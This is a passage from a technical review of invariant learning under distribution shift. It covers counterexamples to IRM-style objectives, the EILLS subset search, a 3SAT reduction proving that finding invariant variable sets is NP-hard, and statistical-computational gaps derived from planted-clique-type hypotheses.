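Their test case has two binary inputs and a balanced binary label. The stable input always equals the label, and the spurious one disagrees with it with probability $\delta_e$. An encoder that sends the two values of the stable input to perpendicular unit vectors reaches the maximum, $J_\star$. Doing the same with the spurious input gives

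$$J_\star-\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta_e(1-\delta_e)\Big).$$

With $a=4$ and a disagreement rate of 1%, the spurious encoder scores 0.278, against a maximum of 0.294. Its score is the same if the disagreement rate becomes 99%, because the formula is symmetric in $\delta_e$ and $1-\delta_e$. But the error of a classifier trained on the encoder then rises from 1% to 99%.

Zhou, Bi and colleagues then added an IRM-style constraint requiring a single linear map of the representation to maximise the coding objective in every training environment. The spurious encoder satisfies this exactly, even when $\delta_e$ differs between environments, because the best map only has to keep the two directions perpendicular, regardless of which label goes with which direction. Full IRM would reject the same encoder whenever two environments had different values of $\delta_e$, since the average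 label given the spurious input would differ. The result therefore concerns a constraint on geometry and does not show that constraints on prediction fail in the same way.

The result also concerns near-optimal solutions. If every combination of inputs occurs in training, the stable encoder scores strictly higher than the spurious one, and every exact optimum leads to zero error in the new environment. But the spurious encoder's score can be arbitrarily close to the optimum while its error in the new environment approaches 100%. An exact optimum can fail only in the noiseless case, where the new environment contains inputs that never occur in training. Zhou, Bi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent would select the spurious encoder.

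In the reported experiment, a network trained on bird photographs with the coding objective, but without the added constraint, correctly classified 46.8% of birds on mismatched backgrounds and only 10.9% of waterbirds on land. This shows that the network was unreliable, but not that ordinary training would have done better.

The paper also proves that if the distribution of the representation within class $y$ changes by at most $\rho_y$ in total variation, and the class frequencies $p_y$ stay the same, the error of any fixed classifier changes by at most $\sum_y p_y\rho_y$. In the 1% example, the within-class change is 0.98, which is exactly how much the error rises. A constraint on within-class distributions would therefore limit the change in error, which the coding constraint does not.

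### Restrictions that remove the counterexamples

These theorems apply to particular objectives combined with particular classes of features. In the two-bit example, the data are sufficient to find the right answer by testing subsets of variables. Regression on both bits fails the test because its coefficients differ between the training environments, at about 0.67 and 0.28 in one and 0.71 and 0.21 in the other. Colour alone also fails, but shape alone passes. The unstable rule passes the linear form of IRM because the representation can combine the two bits into one number before the test, which leaves only a single multiplier to check. The counterexample no longer works if the representation can only select variables and each selected variable keeps its own coefficient.

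Restricting the representation to linear functions does not rule out the unstable rule, which is itself linear in the two bits. The guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues for linear features does not apply either, because its general-position condition fails at the unstable rule. The gradient vectors from all possible environments lie along a single line there, so adding more environments with the same $\alpha$ cannot make the condition hold.

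The non-linear construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues is impossible with linear features, because a linear representation cannot ignore $z_s$ inside the balls and use it outside them. Their theorem for the linear case shows that, with enough sufficiently varied environments, the representation uses no spurious features.

Kamath and colleagues give a condition on the environments that allows non-linear features. They assume finitely many possible inputs and labels, and that the probability of each combination is an analytic function of some parameters, meaning that its behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere. Then, for almost any choice of two or more training environments, every predictor that satisfies full IRM's constraint in training also satisfies it in the rest of the family. Continuity alone is too weak, because the family could start to change in a new way just outside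 the training range. For the linear form of IRM, or for inputs with infinitely many values, their proof requires a continuous range of training environments. The two-environment guarantee therefore does not cover the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which has infinitely many possible inputs.

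## Why finding an invariant set of variables is NP-hard

Giving each selected variable its own coefficient rules out the unstable two-bit rule, but a selection method must still choose among the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ variables. Fan and colleagues proposed an objective for this choice, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), and minimised it by searching every subset. They left open whether a faster algorithm could do as well under the same identification condition. Gu and colleagues have since proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every input whether a useful invariant set exists, even with only two environments whose covariances are known exactly.

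### The exhaustive search in EILLS

EILLS adds a penalty to the average squared error. Write $r^{(e)}=Y^{(e)}-\beta^\top X^{(e)}$ for the error of the linear rule $\beta$ in environment $e$. At the population level the objective is

$$Q_\gamma(\beta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\Big\{\mathbb E\big[(r^{(e)})^2\big]+\gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq0}\big(\mathbb E[r^{(e)}X_j^{(e)}]\big)^2\Big\}.$$

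The inner sum runs only over the variables the rule uses. The penalty is zero exactly when the error is uncorrelated with each of those variables in every environment, which means $\beta$ is the best linear rule on them in each environment.

A penalty over all the variables would reject the correct rule. In the earlier two-variable example, the error of the correct rule $X_1$ has covariance $s/2$ with $X_2$, the effect of strength $s$. That covariance should not count against a rule that ignores $X_2$.

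For a fixed set of variables the objective is quadratic in the coefficients, so a computer can minimise it by solving one system of linear equations. The search repeats this for each set and keeps the lowest value. With strengths $s=1$ and $s=2$ there are four sets to compare:

| Variables used | Lowest value at $\gamma=0$ | Lowest value at $\gamma=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $X_1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
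| $X_2$ | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Without the penalty, the search picks both variables, as ordinary regression does. It picks the correct set once $\gamma$ exceeds about 17. Fan and colleagues show that, except near ties such as $s_1s_2=1$, the required $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $(s_1+s_2)^2/(s_1-s_2)^2$. This ratio is 9 here, but it would be 1,681 for strengths of 2 and 2.1. A larger $\gamma$ requires more data.

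Gradient descent cannot replace the search, because the objective jumps when a coefficient becomes zero. Adding $X_2$ to the rule $X_1$ with a weight of one millionth activates the term for $X_2$ and raises the objective by 12.5 at $\gamma=20$. As long as both weights are non-zero, the objective is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a minimum value of 0.54. Gradient descent converges to this minimum and misses the better value of 0.50, which requires a weight of exactly zero.

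Statistically, EILLS performs well. In the well-conditioned case its coefficient error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n|\mathcal E|}}+\frac dn$$

with $n$ samples per environment, and the first term is the usual rate for linear regression on all the data. In a 2023 simulation with 12 variables, three of them direct causes, the squared coefficient error was about 0.1 with 200 samples per environment. The error of pooled regression stayed near 4 however much data Fan and colleagues supplied.

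Twelve variables have only 4,096 subsets. At a million subsets per second, searching all subsets of 30 variables would take 18 minutes, and searching those of 50 would take 36 years. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) concludes that EILLS is infeasible even for moderate $d$, whereas modern datasets may have thousands of variables or more. But the $2^d$ running time applies to one way of minimising one objective, and a better algorithm might avoid checking every subset.

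### The theorem

To exclude this possibility, Gu and colleagues studied a question that any such algorithm would have to answer. The input consists of the covariance matrices $\Sigma^{(1)},\Sigma^{(2)}$ of the variables in two environments and the vectors $u^{(1)},u^{(2)}$ of their covariances with the label. The question is whether some set $S$ satisfies

$$\beta^{(1,S)}=\beta^{(2,S)}\neq0.$$

Deciding whether there is an invariant set of variables whose coefficients are not all zero is NP-hard. The nonzero condition is needed because the empty set is always invariant, so without it the answer would always be yes.

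Finding an invariant set is NP-hard even when the algorithm receives the exact covariances, so sampling error is not the cause. Even deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard. This decision problem is also in NP, because two regressions are enough to check a proposed set. It is therefore NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it exists if and only if one exists for 3SAT.

### Translating a formula into two environments

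The proof translates any 3SAT formula into two environments that share a non-trivial invariant set exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Suppose the formula has $k$ clauses, each consisting of three terms joined by "or". There are eight ways to make three terms true or false, and seven of them satisfy the clause. Gu and colleagues create one input variable for each of these seven ways in each clause, plus one extra variable, so that

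$$d=7k+1.$$

Including a variable in $S$ represents choosing the corresponding way to satisfy its clause. The hard part is designing covariances for which $S$ is invariant only if the choices are complete and consistent.

Environment 1 is as simple as possible. The variables are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each has covariance 1 with the label, so $\Sigma^{(1)}$ is the identity matrix and $u^{(1)}$ is a vector of ones. A regression on any set then gives every variable in it a coefficient of 1. If $S$ is invariant, its coefficients in environment 2 must also equal 1, which means that

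$$\sum_{j'\in S}\Sigma^{(2)}_{jj'}=u^{(2)}_j\qquad\text{for every }j\in S.$$

Testing a set now only requires adding up matrix entries.

The conflicts between choices go into environment 2. Let $A$ be a $7k\times7k$ matrix with a 1 wherever two choices are incompatible and a 0 elsewhere. Two different choices for the same clause are always incompatible. Choices for different clauses are incompatible if they give some variable of the formula opposite values. (If a clause mentions the same variable twice, a choice may contradict itself, and then it gets a 1 on the diagonal.) The covariances are

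$$\Sigma^{(2)}=\begin{bmatrix}5dI+A&\tfrac12\mathbf 1\\[2pt]\tfrac12\mathbf 1^\top&5d\end{bmatrix},\qquad u^{(2)}=\begin{bmatrix}(5d+\tfrac12)\mathbf 1\\[2pt]5d+\tfrac k2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The large diagonal entries outweigh the rest of each row, which makes $\Sigma^{(2)}$ a valid covariance matrix. Filling in the entries takes on the order of $d^2$ steps, so the translation is fast.

For a choice $j$ in $S$, the equation above becomes

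$$5d+(\text{conflicts of } j \text{ within } S)+\tfrac12[\text{extra variable in }S]=5d+\tfrac12,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The number of conflicts is an integer, so only the extra variable can supply the missing half. A set that contains any choice must therefore contain the extra variable, and none of its choices may conflict.

The equation for the extra variable is

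$$5d+\tfrac12(\text{number of choices in }S)=5d+\tfrac k2,$$

so $S$ must contain exactly $k$ choices. Since two choices for the same clause would conflict, there is one for each clause. They never give a variable opposite values, so together they define an assignment that satisfies the whole formula. In the other direction, a satisfying assignment picks out one way of satisfying each clause, and the corresponding set passes all the equations. (This assumes that every variable appears in some clause.)

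### From one clause to eight

A single clause such as ($v_1$ or $v_2$ or $v_3$) gives $d=8$ and $5d=40$. Variables 1 to 7 are the choices, and variable 8 is the extra one.

| Set | Sum for each choice (must be 40.5) | Sum for variable 8 (must be 40.5) | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{3\}$ | 40 | not in the set | No |
| $\{8\}$ | no choices | 40 | No |
| $\{3,8\}$ | 40 + 0.5 = 40.5 | 40 + 0.5 = 40.5 | Yes |
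| $\{1,2,8\}$ | 40 + 1 + 0.5 = 41.5 | 40 + 1 = 41 | No |

The seven sets $\{t,8\}$ pass, and no other non-empty set does. These sets correspond to the seven assignments that satisfy the clause. The set $\{1,2,8\}$, for example, fails because its regression coefficients are all 1 in environment 1 but about 0.976, 0.976 and 0.988 in environment 2.

Choices for two clauses can conflict when the clauses share a variable, as in ($v_1$ or $v_2$ or $v_3$) and (not $v_1$ or $v_4$ or $v_5$). Now $d=15$, and there are $7\times7=49$ ways to pick one choice per clause. Four of the first clause's choices make $v_1$ true and three make it false, and for the second clause these counts are reversed. So $4\times3+3\times4=24$ pairs give $v_1$ the same value, and these pairs give 24 invariant sets. Counting assignments directly gives the same number, because each clause excludes four of the 32 assignments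 to the five variables and no assignment fails both clauses, which leaves $32-4-4=24$.

An unsatisfiable formula leads to environments with no non-trivial invariant set. One example is the formula made of all eight clauses on $v_1,v_2,v_3$, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Each clause excludes a different one of the eight assignments, so none is left. The corresponding problem has $d=57$ variables and about $1.4\times10^{17}$ subsets, and the coefficients of every non-empty subset change between the environments.

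Some of these subsets are close to invariant. Setting all three variables to false satisfies every clause except ($v_1$ or $v_2$ or $v_3$). For the set containing the seven corresponding choices and the extra variable, all seven equations for the choices hold, but the equation for the extra variable gives 288.5 instead of 289. In environment 2, the extra variable's coefficient is then 1.0018, and the others are within 0.00001 of 1.

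If we delete the clause ($v_1$ or $v_2$ or $v_3$), the only satisfying assignment sets everything to false. The problem shrinks to $d=50$ and has exactly one non-trivial invariant set, with eight variables. Searching only smaller sets would find none, because every non-trivial invariant set in these constructions has $k+1$ variables.

### Hardness with only one invariant set

The one-clause problem has seven invariant sets that fit the data equally well, so it violates the identification condition. Gu and colleagues show that the search is hard even when the right answer is unambiguous, by making the translation preserve the number of solutions. A formula with exactly one satisfying assignment becomes a problem that meets the identification condition and has exactly one non-trivial invariant set. A formula with no satisfying assignment also becomes a problem that meets the condition, with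 the empty set as the right answer.

It remains to show that 3SAT is hard for formulas known to have at most one satisfying assignment. The proof uses a technique from the 1980s that removes satisfying assignments at random. It picks a random group of variables and requires an even number of them to be true, which removes about half of the assignments. For example, the clause ($v_1$ or $v_2$ or $v_3$) has seven satisfying assignments. Requiring an even number of $v_1$ and $v_2$ to be true leaves three, and then requiring the same of $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves only the assignment in which all three variables are true.

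These conditions can be written as ordinary clauses using additional variables. The original variables determine the values of the new ones, so adding them doesn't change the number of solutions. The number of conditions needed to leave a single solution isn't known in advance, so the algorithm tries different numbers and repeats the process. Some attempt will very probably leave exactly one solution if the original formula has any, and adding conditions cannot create a solution if it has none.

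This is why the result for identifiable problems relies on randomised reductions. A fast algorithm for these problems would give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm with a small probability of error. Most researchers think this is impossible, but nobody has proved that it follows from P ≠ NP alone. The hardness result for identifiable problems therefore relies on a slightly stronger assumption than the general theorem does.

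### Approximate solutions

An exact invariant set may be more than a user needs. Gu and colleagues also consider algorithms that return any coefficient vector $\bar\beta$ whose predictions are close to those of some non-trivial invariant rule $\beta^{(S)}$, whenever one exists. They assume that the label has no noise beyond what the inputs explain, and they measure closeness by

$$\frac{\tfrac12\sum_e\mathbb E\big[\big((\bar\beta-\beta^{(S)})^\top X^{(e)}\big)^2\big]}{\sum_e\mathbb E\big[(Y^{(e)})^2\big]}.$$

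A polynomial-time algorithm that always made this ratio smaller than $1/(20d)$ would also solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

The proof rounds the algorithm's estimated coefficients, since the correct coefficients in the translated problems are all 0 or 1. The denominator is at most $10d^2$, so the numerator is below $d/2$ for any algorithm that meets the target. Every eigenvalue of the average covariance matrix is at least $2d$, so the squared coefficient errors add up to less than $1/4$. Each estimate is therefore within $1/2$ of the correct value, so rounding recovers the set, and two regressions confirm it.

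For the problem with 57 variables, $1/(20d)$ is about 0.09%, so this result alone would still allow a fast algorithm with an error of 1%. Gu and colleagues strengthen it by showing that, for any fixed $\epsilon>0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of order $d^{-\epsilon}$ unless P = NP.

The stronger bound comes from adding many irrelevant variables to a core of $7k+1$, which brings the total number, $d$, to about $k^{3/\epsilon}$. The added variables have the same covariances with each other in both environments, but their covariance with the label is $1/k$ in one and $-3/k$ in the other. No invariant set can include any of them, because the same coefficients and covariances would have to produce both values. An error that is small as a function of the core's size is much less small as a function of $d$.

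This is mathematically valid, since $k^{3/\epsilon}$ is a polynomial in $k$ when $\epsilon$ is fixed, but the problems become enormous. At $\epsilon=0.3$, a formula with 100 clauses has a core of 701 variables and needs $10^{20}$ variables in total. The bound therefore gives little information about accuracy on datasets of ordinary size. Gu and colleagues also leave open the case $\epsilon=0$, so a fast algorithm with a small constant error remains possible.

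Aiming directly for low worst-case error does not avoid the difficulty. Consider all distributions that preserve the stable relation and in which the label's noise and each input have variance at most $\sigma^2$. Fan and colleagues prove that the stable rule $\beta^*$ has a worst-case squared error of $\sigma^2$ over these distributions, and that any other linear rule $\beta$ has at least

$$\sigma^2+\sigma^2\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2.$$

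In the problems with a single invariant set, $\beta^*$ again consists of zeros and ones. If the worst-case error of $\beta$ is below $1.25\sigma^2$, each of its coefficients is within $1/2$ of the corresponding coefficient of $\beta^*$, so rounding them recovers the set. A fast algorithm that always came within 25% of the best worst-case error would therefore solve these problems too.

The problem is also hard for algorithms that work from samples. Given the exact covariances, we can generate normally distributed data with those covariances and run such an algorithm on the data. If the algorithm found the invariant set with high probability, using polynomially many samples and polynomial time, it would solve the original problem in randomised polynomial time.

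### Restrictions that do not help

One could hope that the stronger condition of Peters and colleagues, which also requires equal noise distributions, makes the search easier. Gu and colleagues show that it doesn't, by adjusting the variance of the label. They set it to

$$100d^5+k+1\quad\text{and}\quad100d^5+5d(k+1)+k$$

in environments 1 and 2. An invariant set from the original construction explains $k+1$ of the variance in environment 1 and $5d(k+1)+k$ in environment 2, so the remaining variance is $100d^5$ in both. For normal data, equal coefficients and equal residual variances imply that the whole conditional distribution is the same. Every set that passed the linear test therefore passes the stronger one.

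In this version the empty set is not invariant, because the label's variance differs between the environments. The problem remains hard even if only one set is invariant, although the subset-testing procedure of Peters and colleagues would then identify that set exactly, given unlimited data and computing time.

Assuming a causal model does not make the problem easy either. An acyclic causal model can reproduce any of these problems that has normal data and a single non-trivial invariant set. In this model, the variables in the set are the direct causes of the label, and the label is their sum plus independent noise. The other variables are generated from the label and its causes, using different equations in each environment to match all the covariances. The label's equation never changes, so modularity alone does not make the direct causes easy to find.

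Many real covariance matrices are sparse, meaning that each variable is correlated with only a few others. The matrix $\Sigma^{(2)}$ above is not sparse, since the extra variable is correlated with all the choices. Gu and colleagues first rewrite the formula so that no variable appears more than 15 times, which limits the number of conflicts. They then replace the extra variable with a chain of variables, one for each clause, where including one means its neighbours must be included too. Every row of the covariance matrices then has fewer than 400 non-zero entries, however large $d$ is, and the problem remains NP-hard.

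Finding an invariant set is NP-hard even when no other set comes extremely close to being invariant. In the construction with added variables, the predictions of every non-invariant set vary between environments by at least $d^{-\epsilon}/1280$ on average, while the label's mean square lies between 1 and 1,000. This lower bound shrinks slowly with $d$. Some other NP-hard problems, by contrast, become easy if the numbers in them are not too large or too finely spaced.

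Simplifying all the environments except one does not make the search easier, because environment 1 is already as simple as it can be. Adding more environments with uncorrelated variables and the same coefficients would not change the set of solutions, so the theorem extends to any larger number of environments. However, it doesn't show that the search stays hard when the additional environments differ in many directions.

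A stronger stability condition requires the selected variables to have the same covariances with each other and with the label in both environments. Finding any such set is easy, since checking the variables one at a time is enough. But deciding whether some such set contains at least a seventh of the variables is NP-hard, by almost the same proof.

### The contrast with sparse regression

Exact sparse regression is also NP-hard, but the lasso still achieves a useful error there in polynomial time. Gu and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, when the inputs may be strongly correlated, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a prediction error that falls faster than $n^{-1/2}$, under a standard complexity assumption. The lasso attains this rate, while exhaustive search achieves $n^{-1}$. With 10,000 samples the two rates are 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants, and both go to zero as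 the sample grows.

More data cannot make up for limited computation in the search for an invariant set. The hardness theorem already assumes exact covariances, which correspond to an infinite sample, and a polynomial-time algorithm still cannot guarantee an error of order $d^{-\epsilon}$ in the worst case.

The lasso works because its penalty, unlike a count of the variables, is convex. Every local minimum of a convex problem is global, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a worse one. The lasso's solution still predicts well because including a few unnecessary variables mainly adds noise. In the invariant problem, however, including a wrong variable can change the coefficients of all the others, and averaging two invariant rules can produce a rule that is not invariant. In the one-clause example, $\{1,8\}$ and $\{2,8\}$ are both invariant, with coefficients of 1. Averaging their rules gives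 weights of $1/2$, $1/2$ and 1 on variables 1, 2 and 8. This rule is not optimal on those variables in either environment, and no other rule on them is optimal in both.

This comparison is between worst-case guarantees, so it does not imply that a typical invariant-learning problem is harder than a typical sparse regression. The lasso needs further conditions on the inputs to reach the faster rate.

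### What remains possible in spite of the theorem

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, but the search might still take fewer than $2^d$ steps for $d$ variables. An algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps would be consistent with the theorem, and for 100 variables that is only 1,024 steps. The theorem also doesn't establish how many variables make the problem impractical. With 20 variables, exhaustive search has only about a million subsets to test.

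The invariant sets in the hard problems are also large, containing about a seventh of all the variables. The theorem therefore does not apply when a known limit on the number of direct causes restricts the search to small subsets. With at most three causes among 1,000 variables, there are about 170 million subsets to check, which takes less than three minutes at a million per second. The theorem also does not cover data with structure that the translated formulas lack.

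The theorem does not show that ordinary datasets are hard. Its covariance matrices encode logical formulas, with entries chosen so that a single conflict breaks the invariance. Real data, such as hospital records, have no particular reason to have this structure. Fan and colleagues report that gradient descent can work in practice on a smoothed version of EILLS, in which each variable has an adjustable probability of being included. They tested this in simulations with 70 variables, which have about $10^{21}$ subsets. The method is not guaranteed to find the global minimum. The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, any fast method of this kind must fail on some inputs, but it does not establish how common those inputs are.

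## When the data suffice but efficient algorithms may not

A problem can be NP-hard whether its difficult inputs are common or rare. How common they are depends on the distribution of inputs, so average-case hardness is always defined for a fixed distribution. *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* (2026) makes this point for a problem about the shape of data.

Some problems that are hard in the worst case are easy on average. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) gives the example of graph bisection, the problem of splitting a network into two equal halves with as few links between them as possible.

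Starting from a random 3SAT formula would not make the worst-case proofs more informative. Brennan and Bresler (2020) note in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* that the classical translations turn random formulas into networks with a very unnatural distribution. The same applies to the basic translation of Gu and colleagues, which produces covariance matrices with the same rigid pattern for every formula.

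### A clique hidden in a random network

Researchers who want evidence that a problem is hard on random inputs usually start from the planted clique problem. The task is to find $K$ points that are all linked to each other, hidden in a network of $m$ points where every other pair is linked with probability $1/2$.

A large planted clique stands out statistically, because the expected number of cliques of size $K$ that arise by chance is

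$$\binom mK2^{-K(K-1)/2}.$$

With a million points and $K=100$, this is about $10^{-1048}$. Chance cliques rarely have more than about $2\log_2 m$ points (40 here), so a search through all groups slightly larger than that would find the planted one, but even at 40 points there are about $10^{192}$ groups to check.

The simplest fast method picks the points with the most links. A typical point has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500, and a clique member has only about 50 more. The method works once $K$ is somewhat larger than $\sqrt m$, because the extra links then exceed the random variation.

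The algorithms in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) find somewhat smaller cliques, of about $0.33\sqrt m$ points in roughly $m^{2.37}$ steps and about $0.11\sqrt m$ points in roughly $m^{3.72}$ steps. Halving the clique size adds about one to the exponent. For cliques of size $m^{1/2-\delta}$, the exponent would keep growing with $m$, so these algorithms would no longer run in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques of that size.

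The evidence that no efficient algorithm exists is indirect. Researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail, including certain random searches and methods based on low-degree polynomials. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) trust a version of the conjecture enough to base an encryption scheme on it and on a second assumption about noisy equations.

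A translation that transfers the conjectured hardness to a statistical problem has to turn random networks into data with the right distribution, without knowing where the clique is. Brennan and Bresler add that it must not weaken the signal by adding much noise. Such translations exist for sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few variables. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) derives the computational barrier in the standard version of that problem from the conjectured hardness of planted clique, at every level of sparsity.

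### Copying a hard problem into every environment

Zhou and colleagues construct a gap of this type for invariant learning. They begin with a prediction problem without environments, which has $d_Z$ input features $Z$ and one numerical label $Y$. The distribution of $Y$ given $Z$ depends only on $v^\top Z$, where $v$ is a hidden unit vector with few non-zero entries. They assume that no efficient algorithm can find $v$.

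Each environment receives its own fresh samples from this problem, plus one added feature:

$$X^{(e)}=\big(Z^{(e)},W^{(e)}\big),\qquad W^{(e)}=\mu_eY^{(e)}+\eta^{(e)},\qquad \eta^{(e)}\sim N(0,1).$$

The strength $\mu_e$ differs between environments, which makes $W$ a spurious feature. If $Y$ has variance 1, $W$ alone explains half of it at $\mu_e=1$ and 80% at $\mu_e=2$, and is easy to detect with ordinary regression. The invariant direction $(v,0)$ puts no weight on $W$. The label's distribution given $v^\top Z$ is the same in every environment because the same process generated $Z$ and $Y$ in all of them.

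To show that the data determine this direction, Zhou and colleagues give every candidate a score. Write a candidate of length 1 as $u=(u_Z,a)$, where $a$ is its weight on $W$, and let $\Phi$ be a measure between 0 and 1 of how well a direction in $Z$ predicts the label. The score is

$$S(u)=\underbrace{(1-a^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_Z}{\|u_Z\|}\right)}_{\text{prediction}}-\lambda\underbrace{\max_{e,e'}\Big(\mathrm{Cov}_e(Y,u^\top X)-\mathrm{Cov}_{e'}(Y,u^\top X)\Big)^2}_{\text{change between environments}}.$$

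The prediction term is zero if $u_Z=0$. The covariance of $Y$ with the $Z$ part is the same in all environments and cancels, so the second term reduces to $a^2\Delta_\mu^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)^2$, where $\Delta_\mu$ is the largest difference between any two strengths $\mu_e$.

Suppose there are two environments with strengths 1 and 2, the label has variance 1, $\Phi(v)=0.5$, and no clearly different direction in $Z$ scores above 0.3. $W$ alone scores $-\lambda$, and an equal mixture of $v$ and $W$ scores $0.25-\lambda/2$. The invariant direction $v$ scores 0.5, clearly higher than all of these alternatives.

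### Few samples, many candidates

An exhaustive search estimates the score of each direction in a fine grid and keeps the best one. The number of directions grows like $(C/\epsilon)^{d-1}$, where $d=d_Z+1$, $\epsilon$ is the grid spacing and $C$ is a constant. With $C/\epsilon=10$ and $d=20$, there are $10^{19}$ directions.

The number of samples grows much more slowly. The probability that sampling noise badly distorts any one score falls exponentially as the sample grows, so a sample proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates is enough to protect all of them at once. That logarithm is about 44 in the example. In general, it is proportional to $d$, and the required sample is polynomial even though the running time is exponential. (The hypothesis guarantees a margin only over directions at least some fixed distance from $v$, and the proof needs that distance to be no larger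 than the desired accuracy.)

No efficient algorithm can do the same, because a fast method for finding invariant directions could be used to find $v$ from samples of $Z$ and $Y$ alone, which the assumption rules out. One could split the samples into two groups, choose a different strength for each, and generate $W$ from $Y$ and random noise, without knowing $v$. One could then run the fast method on these two artificial environments and delete the entry for $W$ from its answer. If the answer is within the distance $\delta_0<1/2$ that the theorem allows, its squared overlap with $v$ is at least $1-\delta_0^2/2$, which is more than 0.875.

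In this construction, the separation $\gamma$ between environments can stay constant as the problem grows, so the hardness does not come from the environments being too similar.

### What the environments contribute

This proof makes very little use of the environments. In the example, the covariance of the spurious feature $W$ with the label is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, while every feature in $Z$ has the same covariance with the label in both. Computing each feature's covariance with the label in each environment is therefore enough to identify $W$ and remove it.

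The hard part is finding $v$ among the remaining features, and comparing environments does not help. Every direction within $Z$ has a stable relation to the label, so only the predictive score $\Phi$ distinguishes $v$ from the others. If $v$ maximises $\Phi$, the combined score already has its maximum at this invariant direction when $\lambda=0$, because putting weight on $W$ does not increase the prediction term. More environments would supply more samples of the same $Z$ and $Y$ but no new kind of information about $v$.

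The theorem thus shows that invariant learning can be hard because an ordinary prediction problem is hard, but not that requiring invariance adds difficulty. Gu and colleagues prove that it can, because it is hard to tell which sets are invariant, but their result covers only worst-case inputs.

An efficient learner could discard $W$ and be unable to find the stable direction that should replace it. This could be a serious problem in practice, though the assumption concerns only finding $v$ and does not rule out predicting $Y$ from $Z$ in some other way.

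### The hypothesis behind the theorem

Zhou and colleagues put everything they need from the original prediction problem into one hypothesis. It supposes that an efficient procedure can turn the input of some random problem into samples of $Z$ and $Y$ with these properties:

- If the input hides no structure, no sparse direction predicts the label.
- If it does, there is a sparse vector $v$ as described above. Its score exceeds that of every clearly different direction by a constant, and the average label given $v^\top Z$ varies by at least a constant amount.
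- Polynomially many samples are enough to estimate the scores of all the candidates accurately.
- An efficient algorithm that found a direction with substantial overlap with $v$ would lead to an efficient algorithm for the random problem.
- No efficient algorithm solves the random problem.

So the hypothesis already states that $v$ is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues are open about this. They call it a "black-box" assumption.

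The single numerical label is the obstacle to deriving it from planted clique. Known translations from planted clique lead to sparse canonical correlation analysis, in which one looks for related directions in two groups of variables, $Z$ and $U$, with cross-covariance $\lambda vw^\top$. (Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the relation, not the penalty weight.) One could try using a weighted sum $Y=g^\top U$ as the label, but its covariance with $Z$ is $\lambda(g^\top w)v$, which points along $v$ and may be easy to estimate.

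For example, suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated features, all variances are 1, and the covariance vector with the label is $0.5v$. Averaging the products $Z_iY_i$ over 100,000 samples estimates this vector with an error of length about 0.1, while the vector itself has length 0.5. One pass through the data is therefore enough to find a direction close to $v$. For the problem to be hard, the label must depend on $v^\top Z$ in a way that such simple averages do not reveal.

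As stated, the hypothesis also implies that no efficient algorithm can find $v$ from any polynomial number of samples. Many known gaps are weaker because they close once there is enough data. For example, in the problem Brennan and Bresler study, sparse regression with corrupted data, the conjectured barrier applies only while the sample is smaller than about $k^2\epsilon^2/\tau^4$, where $k$ is the number of non-zero coefficients, $\epsilon$ the corrupted fraction and $\tau$ the target error.

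### Possible replacements for the hypothesis

To remove the hypothesis, someone would have to find a specific prediction problem with these properties and derive its hardness from an established assumption. Proving the gap without any hardness assumption would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is far beyond current techniques. This is because checking the score of one candidate is fast, so if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could also find the best candidate.

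One candidate comes from research on neural networks. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, study labels of the form

$$Y=\cos(2\pi q\,v^\top Z)+\text{small noise},$$

where $Z$ is standard normal in $d$ dimensions and the frequency $q$ is at least $2\sqrt d$. In 100 dimensions, the label then completes a full cycle whenever $v^\top Z$ changes by 0.05. These oscillations average out, so the label has practically no correlation with any low power of the features. Song and colleagues show that exhaustive search can learn the rule from a number of samples only slightly more than proportional to $d$. They also prove that an efficient algorithm that predicted even a little better than chance, with noise of inverse-polynomial size, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many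 dimensions). Modern cryptography relies on the worst-case hardness of those problems.

The vector $v$ is not sparse here, but the argument of Zhou and colleagues doesn't rely on sparsity, since their search covers all directions. Accuracy is a more serious mismatch. In 100 dimensions at $q=20$, a direction with an overlap of 0.99 with $v$ still gives predictions that are practically uncorrelated with the label. The theorem of Song and colleagues therefore rules out finding $v$ very precisely, but it does not directly rule out finding $v$ roughly, and the hypothesis requires ruling out both.

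Reductions could also start from Brennan and Bresler's variant of planted clique, which reveals a little information about where the clique is. For instance, the solver may know that the points form $K$ equal groups and that the clique has one point in each. Assuming such variants are hard, they derive hardness for several problems with a single numerical label, including mixtures of sparse regressions, for which no reduction from ordinary planted clique was known.

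Such a mixture would need changes to fit the hypothesis. If the label follows $v^\top Z$ in half the examples and $-v^\top Z$ in the other half, its covariance with $Z$ cancels, so the simple estimate cannot be used to find $v$. But the average label given $v^\top Z$ is then always zero, and the hypothesis requires it to vary.

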